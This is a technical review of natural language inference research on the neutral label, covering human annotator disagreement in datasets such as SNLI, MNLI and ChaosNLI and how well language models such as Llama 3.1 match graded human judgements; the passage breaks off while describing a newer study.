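# Do language models match graded human judgement on neutral inferences?

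## The neutral label and what it means to match graded human judgement

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program takes a short text, the premise, as true and judges whether a second statement, the hypothesis, follows from it. The answer is entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Computational linguists have worked on the task since at least the early 2000s, for much of that time under the name "recognising textual entailment", and for years it was a standard test of how well language models understand text.

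The neutral label is the troublesome one because it covers both hypotheses that the premise has no bearing on and hypotheses that most readers would call likely. Readers disagree about many of these. A model that doesn't match the benchmark's label on such an item may still agree with most people.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first very large collection, the Stanford corpus or SNLI, with some 570,000 pairs. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as a worked example:

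- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption doesn't establish either. For about a tenth of the pairs, four workers who hadn't written the hypothesis also chose a label. The writer's label counted as the fifth vote, and any label with at least three votes became the pair's official label. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed much the same procedure for MNLI. This corpus has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of American speech and writing, including phone calls and travel guides.

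In both corpora, the five votes were unanimous on only about 58% of the pairs that went through this check. Bowman and colleagues also measured agreement on each label with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

### Two definitions of entailment

What counts as neutral depends on what counts as entailment, and two definitions of entailment are in use. Under the older one, which comes from formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. For example, "two dogs are running through an outdoor field" entails "there are animals outdoors". Entailment in this sense has no degrees, because a single conceivable exception, however far-fetched, rules it out.

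Logical entailment requires the conclusion to be true in every possible situation where the premise is true. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) showed with counterexamples that this standard is both too generous and too strict for ordinary text. It is too generous because a self-contradictory premise is true in no situation and so entails everything, and because a few axioms entail every theorem that follows from them, including those no reader could work out. It is too strict because "There are Algerians in Paris" does not entail that there are Algerians in France, because Paris could belong to another country in some possible situation. Similarly, a report that most of the passengers in a crash survived does not entail that some died, though nearly anyone would take it that way, since a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have written "all".

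The second definition grew out of a series of public competitions run by PASCAL, a research network. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, worded it in a form that later organisers repeated in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*: a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would typically conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The definition assumes common background knowledge and an ordinary understanding of the language. An example from the annotation guidelines in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) shows how far the definition departs from logic. The item concerned a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that the cardinal died in 1993. In theory, he could have been badly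 wounded and died the following year. The organisers still counted the hypothesis as entailed because they accepted very probable inferences. They also called their task definition "clearly not mature yet" and expected it to change.

In 2005 Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued for a stricter definition, one that would fix how much world knowledge may enter into an inference and separate entailment proper from implicature, meaning what a speaker suggests without strictly asserting it (the passengers who died are an example). Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should feel natural to people without training, and that language technology should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes the exchange as a choice between a precise task that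 may be impractical and an organic one that may be ill-defined. The field never formally settled the matter, but it moved towards Manning's view, and the big crowdsourced corpora use light instructions and untrained raters.

The choice matters a good deal for contested items, those on which raters are substantially split. Anyone who wants a narrowly defined task can treat a split as a fault in the guidelines, since some raters counted an implicature, others didn't, and a sharper rule would bring them into agreement. Those who side with Manning have no such rule to appeal to. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) say explicitly in *Distributed NLI* that stipulating one legitimate label for such items would give up the naturalness that was the point of the exercise, so they keep the split and try to predict it.

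Korman and colleagues revise the definition so that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader "would be justified in inferring" it. Their definition depends on what readers have good reason to infer, rather than what they actually infer. An inference that a large majority of readers draw comes close to being an entailment on Dagan's wording, but on Korman's the majority could be wrong. Studies that score models against human votes rely on what readers actually infer, usually without arguing for that choice.

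### What ends up under neutral

SNLI and MNLI follow neither definition exactly. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had to produce a sentence that was "definitely correct", which sounds like a logical standard, but they were also told to use "what you know about the world". Neutral was whatever remained. Williams and colleagues define it as the case where neither of the other two conditions applies. When Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) later collected new votes on items from both corpora for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, the third option was "Neither (Neutral)".

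A residual category like this is very wide. Suppose a reader assigns the hypothesis a probability *p* given the premise, and answers entailment when *p* is at or above an upper threshold, contradiction when it is at or below a lower one, and neutral in between. Under the logical definition, the thresholds are 1 and 0, and neutral covers everything from barely possible to nearly certain. Under Dagan's definition, the upper threshold drops to wherever "most likely" begins, so some probable hypotheses move from neutral to entailment even though the reader's probabilities haven't changed.

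In one SNLI item, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five original labels were entailment. When Nie and colleagues put the item to 100 new raters, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. The two groups probably agreed that the woman was likely to be listening to music, but differed on whether "likely" is enough for entailment.

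The hypotheses at the other end of the category are ones that the premise neither supports nor undermines. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had people rate hypotheses on a sliding bar from definitely not true to definitely true. Their example for the midpoint has a premise about a woman on a beach with her feet in the water and the hypothesis that she has brown hair. The premise gives no information about her hair, so the slider belongs in the centre. The threshold picture doesn't fit this case perfectly, because a rater who considers how common brown hair is might well put *p* above one half. The midpoint can mean either "even odds" or "no grounds to judge", and the rating alone doesn't show which. A hypothesis can also be neutral because there are strong reasons both for and against it.

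The first PASCAL challenge had largely avoided these uncertain cases. Its items carried only two labels, true and false, and the organisers told annotators to avoid vague examples where the inference had some probability that was not clearly very high. SNLI and MNLI instead asked for a hypothesis that *might* be true, which filled about a third of each corpus with possible middle cases. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which uses the votes collected by Nie and colleagues in work on training language models with ambiguous labels, still describes neutral as something that "may be true but is uncertain".

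### The Liddy item

One MNLI item illustrates the difficulty and will serve as a running example. The premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". Its original label is neutral, but of the 100 people who labelled it for Nie and colleagues, 66 chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction.

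Both large groups have read the sentence correctly. If Liddy's and Bob's were the only campaigns on offer, the better one is also the best, and the hypothesis follows. A rater who allows for a third campaign should say neutral, and so should one who notices that a job can be better (for a career, say) without being more likeable. Those possibilities make the original label right under the logical definition, but the 66 raters who chose entailment have a good case under Dagan's.

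The original neutral label also won by only three votes to two, because Nie and colleagues took from SNLI and MNLI only items on which the winning label had exactly three of the five votes. If 32% of a population favours neutral, five independent votes from it would produce a neutral majority about 19% of the time. The actual votes were not quite independent, since one came from the person who wrote the hypothesis with a label already in mind, but sampling variation is enough to explain a result like this one.

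Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, gave the item to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. It answered entailment, which is wrong by the original label but matches the later majority.

### Three questions a study may ask

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the benchmark's label. It depends on which label the benchmark uses. Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the annotators or the model were. If one model gives entailment a probability of 0.98 on the Liddy item and another gives it 0.60, both answer entailment and get the same score.

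A study may instead compare the model's whole distribution over the three labels with the human shares of 0.66, 0.32 and 0.02. On this comparison, the model at 0.60 does much better than the one at 0.98, provided most of its remaining probability is on neutral. Zhou and colleagues made this a separate task, in which a model has to predict how a large population would vote. The target describes the group, so no single rater need hold a view close to 66 to 32.

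That is why the third question, whether a model's likelihood ratings resemble human ones, is separate from the second. Here each person rates how likely the hypothesis is, as on Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider, and so does the model. Two different populations could have produced the vote on the Liddy item. In one, everybody thinks the hypothesis is about 80% likely, and two-thirds of them consider that enough for entailment. In the other, two-thirds are certain it follows and the rest see an open question. Both would produce the same three-way votes, but the first population's ratings would bunch around 80 and the second's would form two clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue more generally that the right models and evaluation depend on whether people share one sense of uncertainty or resolve uncertainty in different ways. Zhou and colleagues treat the distribution of votes and a person's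 own likelihood judgement as different in meaning, though they allow that the two may be connected, because a person's judgement can shift with what they believe others think.

Researchers can get a graded answer from a model in three ways. The first is to read its answer-token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can present the item as a multiple-choice question, look up the probabilities of the letters that stand for the three labels, and rescale them to sum to one. If ℓᵢ is the log-probability of option *i*, its share is exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Madaan and colleagues used this method, taking the most probable letter as the model's answer and the full set of shares as its distribution. The second way is repeated sampling, which means putting the same question to the model many times with some randomness in its output and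 counting the answers. If the model outputs a letter immediately and the sampling uses its unaltered probabilities, the proportions converge on the shares from the first method. With a true share of 66%, a hundred samples will land within about five percentage points roughly two times in three. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the counts also reflect the different lines of reasoning it might produce, which a single reading of the letter probabilities would miss. The third way is to ask for a verbalised likelihood, a number from 0 to 100 that the model outputs as its answer. This needs no access to the model's internals and gives a number in the same form as a human slider rating.

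The first two methods produce a distribution over labels, so they suit comparison with votes, while a verbalised likelihood suits comparison with ratings. Even the numbers from a single method can be read in more than one way. A share of 0.66 for entailment might be the model's confidence that entailment is the right label, or its estimate of the share of people who would choose it. The first reading raises the question of calibration, which is whether the model's confidence matches how often its answer is correct. Joris Baan and co-authors, whose work Madaan and colleagues cite, argued in 2024 that the same probabilities can be interpreted either way. On an item where everyone agrees, a good model would give nearly the same number under both interpretations. On the Liddy item the two numbers can differ, because a model could be quite sure that the majority says entailment and equally sure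 that a third of people do not.

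## What repeated ratings show about human disagreement on neutral items

Ratings of the same item can differ for at least three reasons. The raters may share a graded belief, in which case they are all uncertain, give the hypothesis about the same probability, and their answers scatter around a common value. They may hold opposed readings, each confident of an answer that others would reject. Or the spread may have little to do with the item, because some raters misread a sentence, clicked the wrong button or use the scale in their own way.

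An average doesn't show which of these happened. Suppose ten people rate three hypotheses from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true):

- The premise describes a man carrying an umbrella, and the hypothesis is that it is raining. All ten raters answer between 55 and 65, with a mean of 60.
- The premise is "She saw the man with the telescope", and the hypothesis is that the man had a telescope. Six raters read it that way and answer 96. The other four think she was looking through the telescope, and answer 6. The mean is 60.
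- The premise describes a woman in a park in running shoes, and the hypothesis is that she is out for a run. Eight raters answer 75, and two drag the slider to the wrong end by mistake and answer 0. The mean is again 60.

A model that outputs 60 matches the mean every time, but it describes what people think only in the umbrella case. This is a practical problem because UNLI, a large set of likelihood ratings, was released with only the averages. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) point out in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* that a score near the middle may come from two raters at the midpoint or from one at each extreme.

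Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research that keeps the sources apart. In simplified form, the rating that person *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

rᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the judgement that people share about the item, δᵢⱼ is this person's own reading of it, ρᵢ is a habit the person brings to every item (such as strictness), and σᵢⱼₜ is a slip on one occasion. If each person rates an item only once, researchers cannot tell δᵢⱼ from σᵢⱼₜ. New raters can show that a minority answer recurs, but they may misread the same confusing sentence. To tell a considered view from a slip, researchers have to ask the same people again.

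### Fifty ratings per item

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether the spread in NLI ratings is just noise around one true value. They drew 100 pairs from each of five collections: SNLI, MNLI, RTE2 (mostly news text, labelled by experts), JOCI (common-sense inferences) and DNC (hypotheses written from templates to test specific features of language). They balanced the sample across the original labels, so only some of the items were neutral. Fifty crowdworkers rated each pair on a slider from −50 to 50, with the numbers hidden.

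The two researchers then discarded 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's and 37 who had fewer than 15 usable ratings. After dropping pairs with too few ratings left, they had 496 pairs averaging 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings within a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes much of the habit term ρ. The correction is rough because every batch held different items.

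For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two curves to the rest. One was a single Gaussian, or bell curve, the shape expected if everybody aimed at the same value and missed by random amounts. The other was a mixture of one or more bell curves, with the number chosen by the fitting procedure. They then compared how probable each curve made the ten set-aside ratings. Adding bell curves always helps to fit the ratings used for fitting, but it helps to predict new ratings only if the added curves capture a pattern that recurs.

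On most pairs, a single curve fit the ratings as well as a mixture of curves did, so one value plus noise is a fair description of them. Where the fits differed, the mixture was nearly always better. On 20% of pairs, it gave a second curve more than a fifth of the total weight, and it seldom needed a third curve. The answer to one of the split pairs depended on whether swatting something is always forceful, and the answer to another depended on whether something must have happened if a person "confesses that" it did.

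The test shows that on about a fifth of these pairs, a mean and a standard deviation miss a pattern that also appears in new ratings. Reading the 20% figure as the share of items with two camps, as is often done, slightly overstates this result. Two equally weighted bell curves of the same width form two visible peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Otherwise, they merge into one broad hump. Slider ratings also pile up at the ends of the scale, and a single bell curve fits that shape badly even when people agree.

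Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree only because isolated sentences leave out context, and found that disagreement increased with more context. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by swapping one word for a related one. Some raters saw only the two words, others saw the two sentences, and others had a full paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one case, raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but when the premise was a paragraph about how people use a particular canal, one group moved towards contradiction and a smaller one stayed near neutral.

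Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could widen the spread without any real difference of opinion. Fatigue shouldn't produce separate clusters, though, so the mixture's advantage over the single curve is a better guide to real disagreement. That advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. Going from sentences to paragraphs made the ratings more scattered but not detectably more divided. Context did not bring people closer together on either measure.

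Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also asked whether the models of the time already captured this uncertainty. They trained a separate copy of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on each of the five collections. BERT's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into a probability for each label. To get comparable human shares, they cut the slider into equal bands, one per label. They kept only the 289 pairs on which the original label, the new majority and BERT's top label all agreed, which gave BERT its best chance of matching the human shares. Cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts another, was 0.37, whereas random samples from BERT's own probabilities would have given 0.03. BERT's confidence also depended more on the collection than on the item. Its probabilities were nearly always spread across the labels on RTE2 and usually concentrated on one label on SNLI.

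### A hundred votes per item

Nie and colleagues kept the three ordinary labels and asked twice as many people. Their collection, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items. (Another part covers a different task, in which people choose the likelier of two explanations.) They took only NLI items with a bare three-vote majority, whether or not models got them wrong. These items were already known to be doubtful, so their rates of disagreement don't apply to SNLI and MNLI as a whole.

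The researchers couldn't use disagreement to spot careless workers, because disagreement was what they wanted to measure. Instead, they built a set of clear items, on which more than 95% of 50 people had agreed. Workers had to get five of these right before they could start, and 40% failed. Those who passed then had to score at least 75% on ten or twelve more. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and workers who did badly lost access. Accuracy on the clear items settled at around 92%.

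This procedure screens out people who don't read the sentences, but it doesn't settle how likely a hypothesis must be to count as "definitely correct", the wording used for entailment. Workers who felt uncertain were told to pick the best category anyway, so the votes don't record their doubt.

Neutral was the most common original label among these doubtful items, at 45%, compared with about a third of each full corpus. After the new votes, the number of items with a neutral majority rose from 677 to 813 in the SNLI part but fell from 721 to 583 in the MNLI part, where entailment majorities rose from 513 to 741. The item about the woman with the headphones moved to neutral, and the Liddy item moved to entailment. The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues suspect that the shift towards entailment is related to MNLI's mix of genres, but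 they leave the cause open.

To find out how far the new votes could be trusted, they had a separate group of 100 people label 200 randomly chosen items from each part. They compared the two groups by Jensen-Shannon distance. For two sets of label shares *p* and *q* with midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, it is

√(½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*)), where KL(*p*‖*m*) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ)

The distance between the two groups' label shares, which is 0 when the shares are identical, averaged 0.061 on SNLI and 0.070 on MNLI. That is about as close as two groups of this size can get, since random samples of 100 from a single population typically differ by around 0.06 when all three labels draw a fair number of votes. The second group's majority label matched the first's on 94% of SNLI items and 86% of MNLI items, but it matched the original labels on only 77.5% and 66%.

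The splits are therefore a stable feature of these items, at least among crowdworkers of this kind. This stability does not identify their cause, since if 30% of readers misread a confusing sentence, about 30% of the next hundred probably will too. Carelessness probably does not explain the larger splits, because workers who are right 92% of the time on clear items would not produce a minority of a third by clicking at random. Workers may still have misread particular items or applied different standards for "definitely".

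The model results from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. Nie and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and four related models on single labels from SNLI and MNLI. On SNLI, the best model's distance from the human shares was 0.220, compared with 0.383 for a uniform guess that gives each label a probability of one third. On MNLI, the best model scored 0.306 and the uniform guess 0.302, so training brought no improvement over guessing. RoBERTa's large version was the most accurate on both corpora but not the closest to the human shares on either. Accuracy fell with human agreement, from about 90% on the items where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least.

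### True and conflicting neutrals

Nighojkar and colleagues argue that the neutral label covers two judgements that researchers shouldn't merge. A judgement is a true neutral when the annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and a conflicting neutral when the annotator finds strong reasons for both. The hair colour of the woman on the beach is clearly a true neutral. Their example of a conflicting neutral is an SNLI item about two people embracing, whose label depends on which way they are facing. In an ordinary embrace they face in opposite directions, but if one is hugging the other from behind, they face the same way. No label got three votes on this item, so people who train models on SNLI normally throw it out.

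The definitions concern an annotator's reasons, and Nighojkar and colleagues had only votes to work with. They used the level of agreement as a stand-in:

A = votes for the most popular label / all votes

A neutral item with high agreement counted as a true neutral, and one with low agreement as a conflicting neutral. The agreement cut-offs tried were 0.8 and 1.

They then compared four ways of adding a fourth class to the usual three (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Three of the schemes each split one of these labels into a high-agreement and a low-agreement class. The other, which earlier researchers had used, put every low-agreement item into a "disagreement" class. They trained five small language models on each scheme and compared F1, a score that is high only if a model finds most members of a class and wrongly includes few other items. The "disagreement" class had the lowest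 F1 with every model and at both cut-offs.

This is a reasonable argument against lumping all disagreement together, but it is weak evidence about people, because a high F1 shows only that a small model can learn to sort items into those classes, not that annotators were in two different states of mind. Splitting entailment or contradiction also beat the catch-all class, so the result isn't specific to neutral.

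The stand-in also fits the definition poorly. Somebody who sees strong reasons on both sides will presumably answer neutral, and if all five annotators do so, the item counts as a true neutral because they agree. An item with three votes for neutral and two for entailment counts as "conflicting" even if nobody saw any case for contradiction. In one MNLI item with that vote, the premise is that a man saw Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. When Nie and colleagues put it to 100 people, 94 chose entailment.

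Nighojkar and colleagues also looked for surface differences. Low-agreement neutrals in SNLI's development and test sets were slightly longer (118 characters against 110) and slightly harder to read. They call the difference marginal and inconclusive, and acknowledge that annotators' own reasons would be a better basis for the distinction.

### Why the votes split

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined the contested items by hand. One annotator developed a list of ten reasons for disagreement from 400 MNLI items in ChaosNLI. A second annotator joined for another 50 and for 60 MNLI items on which no label had a majority. Both had graduate training in linguistics. The reasons concern the meaning of the sentences, gaps in the instructions and the habits of raters. On the items both annotators labelled, their agreement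 was 0.69 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

The most common reason for disagreement was "probabilistic enrichment", where the hypothesis is likely but not certain, which on its own accounted for 29% of the items in the first round. Vague or ambiguous words came next, with 17% in the first round and 29% in the second. Doubt over whether two expressions refer to the same person or event accounted for about 12%.

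Vote counts alone would not have revealed these causes. The Liddy item's split of 66, 32 and 2 has close matches elsewhere in ChaosNLI, and Jiang and de Marneffe give each a different explanation:

| Premise and hypothesis, in brief | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods; he thinks it absurd | 63 | 35 | 2 | The inference is likely but not certain |
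| A speaker asks about small kids; the hypothesis asks about any children | 65 | 33 | 2 | The instructions don't say when one question entails another |
| Something sounds convincing when the townsfolk say it; they think it convincing | 68 | 27 | 5 | Raters lean towards entailment when sentences share many words |

Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that the Sir James votes may reflect a probability that each rater holds, so that 63% could represent an individual's degree of belief. The votes alone can't establish this because, as with the Liddy item, people may share one belief and disagree about whether it is strong enough for entailment.

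Opposed readings are easier to see when hardly anyone chooses neutral. In one MNLI item, a speaker complains that a place is too small because people had to squeeze to fit 40,000 in, and the hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." The original votes were three for entailment and two for contradiction. A capacity of 40,000 may be small for a stadium, which supports entailment, but it is still a lot of people, which supports contradiction. An averaged rating would put this item in the middle of the scale, although neither reading is neutral.

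The taxonomy also showed that raters often accept a hypothesis as entailed when it adds a minor detail that the premise lacks, though this depends on the detail. In three examples that are neutral by strict logic, 97 of 100 people accepted the addition of "said the report" at the end of a sentence, 32 accepted "American" attached to the subject, and only 7 accepted "all year round" in a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment.

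Raters don't always disagree on items that give them a reason to. On 13% of the items with a merely probable inference, at least 80 of the 100 raters chose the same label. The reasons also come from linguists looking at other people's votes, and Jiang and de Marneffe acknowledge that it is hard to be certain what the raters had in mind.

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that researchers should concentrate on ambiguity in the text, since better instructions can fix many of the other problems. They also say that no established method can separate disagreement due to ambiguity from disagreement due to instructions or rater habits. Their category of ambiguity is broad because it includes inferences that are merely probable. A reader can understand every word about Sir James's nod and still not know what he thinks, so the nod isn't ambiguous in the way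 the telescope sentence is.

### Asking the same people again

For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators, students of computational linguistics and one of the researchers, label 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. The annotators could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

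A label counted as an error if none of the people who gave it still stood by their explanation. Some errors were accidents. For an item about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator chose entailment with the explanation that "the speaker does not understand", which has no connection with the text. In another item, the premise gives the price of a newspaper insert as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this entailment, apparently mistaking cents for dollars.

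By this standard, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained at least one error. Before the check, each item had an average of 1.76 different labels. Removing labels that annotators had given and then abandoned lowered the average to 1.50 and raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on the measure Jiang and de Marneffe used. A stricter filter, which kept an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it, left 1.28 labels per item and raised agreement to 0.69.

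Some of this increase is automatic, since a filter that requires colleagues' approval will remove minority labels whether or not they are mistaken. The self-check may also have removed labels that were not mistakes, because annotators saw other people's explanations before judging their own and some may have changed their minds. Together, the two filters removed much of the apparent variation, but a good deal remained.

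When annotators rechecked their own explanations, they stood by 94% of those for neutral labels, compared with 84% for entailment and 82% for contradiction. Of the 153 neutral explanations that failed this self-check or the check by other annotators, 92 failed only the second. So annotators who chose neutral rarely considered it a mistake afterwards, and most of the disputes were between people with settled but different views.

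Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data to see whether disagreement comes mainly from items or from people. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When they counted only answers that the annotator later rejected, annotators varied more, with 1.19 against 0.05 for items. They conclude that several coherent points of view fit the data better than a single truth with errors around it.

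That conclusion rests on four people, which is very few for estimating how much people vary. The second analysis also measures how readily people reject their own earlier work, which may reflect self-criticism more than reading. Chew and colleagues' analysis of who accepted whose explanations is more informative. Judges differed a lot in general strictness (1.08), and items differed nearly as much in how acceptable their explanations were (0.97). Particular annotators also tended to accept or reject each other's explanations, but this effect was smaller (0.48). Only this last effect suggests shared ways of reading. Strictness is the habit term ρ, and it would make people disagree even if they understood every sentence the same way.

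### The reasons raters give

Written explanations come closer to the evidence that Nighojkar and colleagues lacked. *LiTEx* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted explanations for 1,002 SNLI items into eight types, such as word meaning, factual knowledge and "absence of mention" (the premise doesn't give the information). Each item had three explanations for one agreed label, and on 61% of items they were of more than one type. Neutral items had the most uniform explanations, with all three of a single type on 52% of them, compared with 22% of entailment items. Absence of mention was strongly associated with neutral. However, the writers were justifying a label the item already had, so their explanations may not reflect how anyone first arrived at it.

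*Agree, Disagree, Explain*, a follow-up by Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by using explanations that people wrote for labels they had chosen themselves. It applies the same eight types to VariErr and to LiveNLI, a set of 122 MNLI items with explanations from crowdworkers. Annotators differed markedly in how often they chose each label. Three of the four VariErr annotators chose neutral more than half the time, one of them nearly 60%, while the fourth chose it 44% of the time. All four had labelled the same 500 items, so the gap must come from the annotators. In LiveNLI, one of the four workers with the most items in common chose neutral 52% of the time, while the other three leaned slightly towards entailment.

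People who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label, but people who chose the same label differed more often in their reasons. The reason categories explain part of this pattern, since writing that the premise doesn't mention something is almost the same as labelling the item "neutral".

In one of the exceptions, an author begins with some hunches about what can go wrong in the management of agencies, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One LiveNLI worker chose neutral because the text gives no information about how plausible they were. Another wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic", and chose contradiction. These two agree about the text but differ over what the label means. A third worker also chose contradiction, but because people who write about a subject probably know something about it, which makes the hypothesis unlikely.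 Counting votes groups the third worker with the second, although the third disagrees with the first over how much an author's likely expertise should count as evidence.

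## Model accuracy on neutral and disputed items

As the Liddy item showed, whether a model's answer counts as correct can depend on which human label researchers use. Measuring how much this matters across a benchmark requires several human judgements on every item. Madaan and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 against 100 judgements per item. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against five. Researchers in finance, law and mathematics have instead scored models against one label per item, settled by a few experts. They report some of the lowest scores on neutral items, but it is hard to know how many of those errors ordinary readers would share.

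### The same answers under two sets of labels

Madaan and colleagues tested three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three models from Mistral. All six were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Without worked examples in the prompt, they did badly on four of the study's five benchmarks. A single example improved their scores sharply, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples.

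The researchers scored the models on ChaosNLI twice, once against the original labels and once against the majority labels. The two labels differed for 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items, but only 11% of the αNLI items, where the task is to choose between explanations and there is no neutral option.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI, original | MNLI, majority | SNLI, original | SNLI, majority |
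|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 53.2 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 | 51.5 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 67.8 |

Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points on MNLI, 0.6 on SNLI and 0.3 on αNLI. Madaan and colleagues suggest that the largest Llama model may have learned to follow the majority, because it scored higher against the majority labels on all three parts. But the smallest Llama model also scored higher against them, by at most 1.5 points.

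These gains are small compared with the number of labels that changed. Among the items whose labels changed, suppose the 405B model matched the new label on *p*% of all MNLI items and the old label on *q*%. Its gain was 5.6 points, so *p* − *q* = 5.6. Labels changed on 32% of items, so *p* + *q* can't exceed 32, and *p* is at most 19. The model therefore matched the new label, which the larger group of raters chose, on at most about three in five of the items whose labels changed.

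Unreliable original labels therefore explain only part of the low scores. Even by the majority labels, the best model missed 30% of the MNLI items. (A person picked at random would also miss many of them, since these are items on which people split.)

The 405B model made most of its errors on items where people disagreed about the label. Madaan and colleagues sorted the items by the entropy of the human votes, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label and highest when the votes divide equally. The 405B model was often close to perfect on the items with the lowest entropy, and its accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose. The 8B model's decline was much less clear, and its accuracy was similar across some levels of disagreement.

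The researchers read 40 of the 405B model's wrong answers on MNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one item, the premise is "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people, while the other 69 chose contradiction. Answers scored as correct can be just as debatable. For the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis that there are no apologies about it, the model chose contradiction, which was the original label. Of the 100 later raters, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral, so the model's answer is wrong by the majority label.

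This review is only suggestive. The published examples come from ChaosNLI, which is limited to items on which only a bare majority of annotators agreed, and the researchers did not review a matching sample of correct answers. A reader who looks for ambiguity in a short sentence without context will usually find some.

Madaan and colleagues also compared the models' answer-token probabilities with the human label distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was lower for larger models, and it fell steadily while the researchers trained two Llama-style models from scratch. Nie and colleagues had found no such benefit from size or accuracy in the models of 2020. All six models were closer than chance to the human votes, but none came near the human-to-human baseline.

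These models are several generations old, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the link between accuracy and human agreement also appears in newer models and on items not selected for disagreement.

### Newer models on originally neutral items

Riedler and colleagues built VariNLI-VE from 225 SNLI items originally labelled neutral. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so they could present each item in two versions, one with the caption as the premise and one with the photo. To get a range of outcomes, they chose equal numbers of items that earlier annotators had labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction when looking at the photo.

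Five people judged both versions of each item, always seeing the caption first. They chose a label, explained it in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The 21 raters were mostly computer science students and researchers, and few were native English speakers. Three were study authors, but they never formed a majority on an item, and the main findings on human disagreement held when their votes were excluded.

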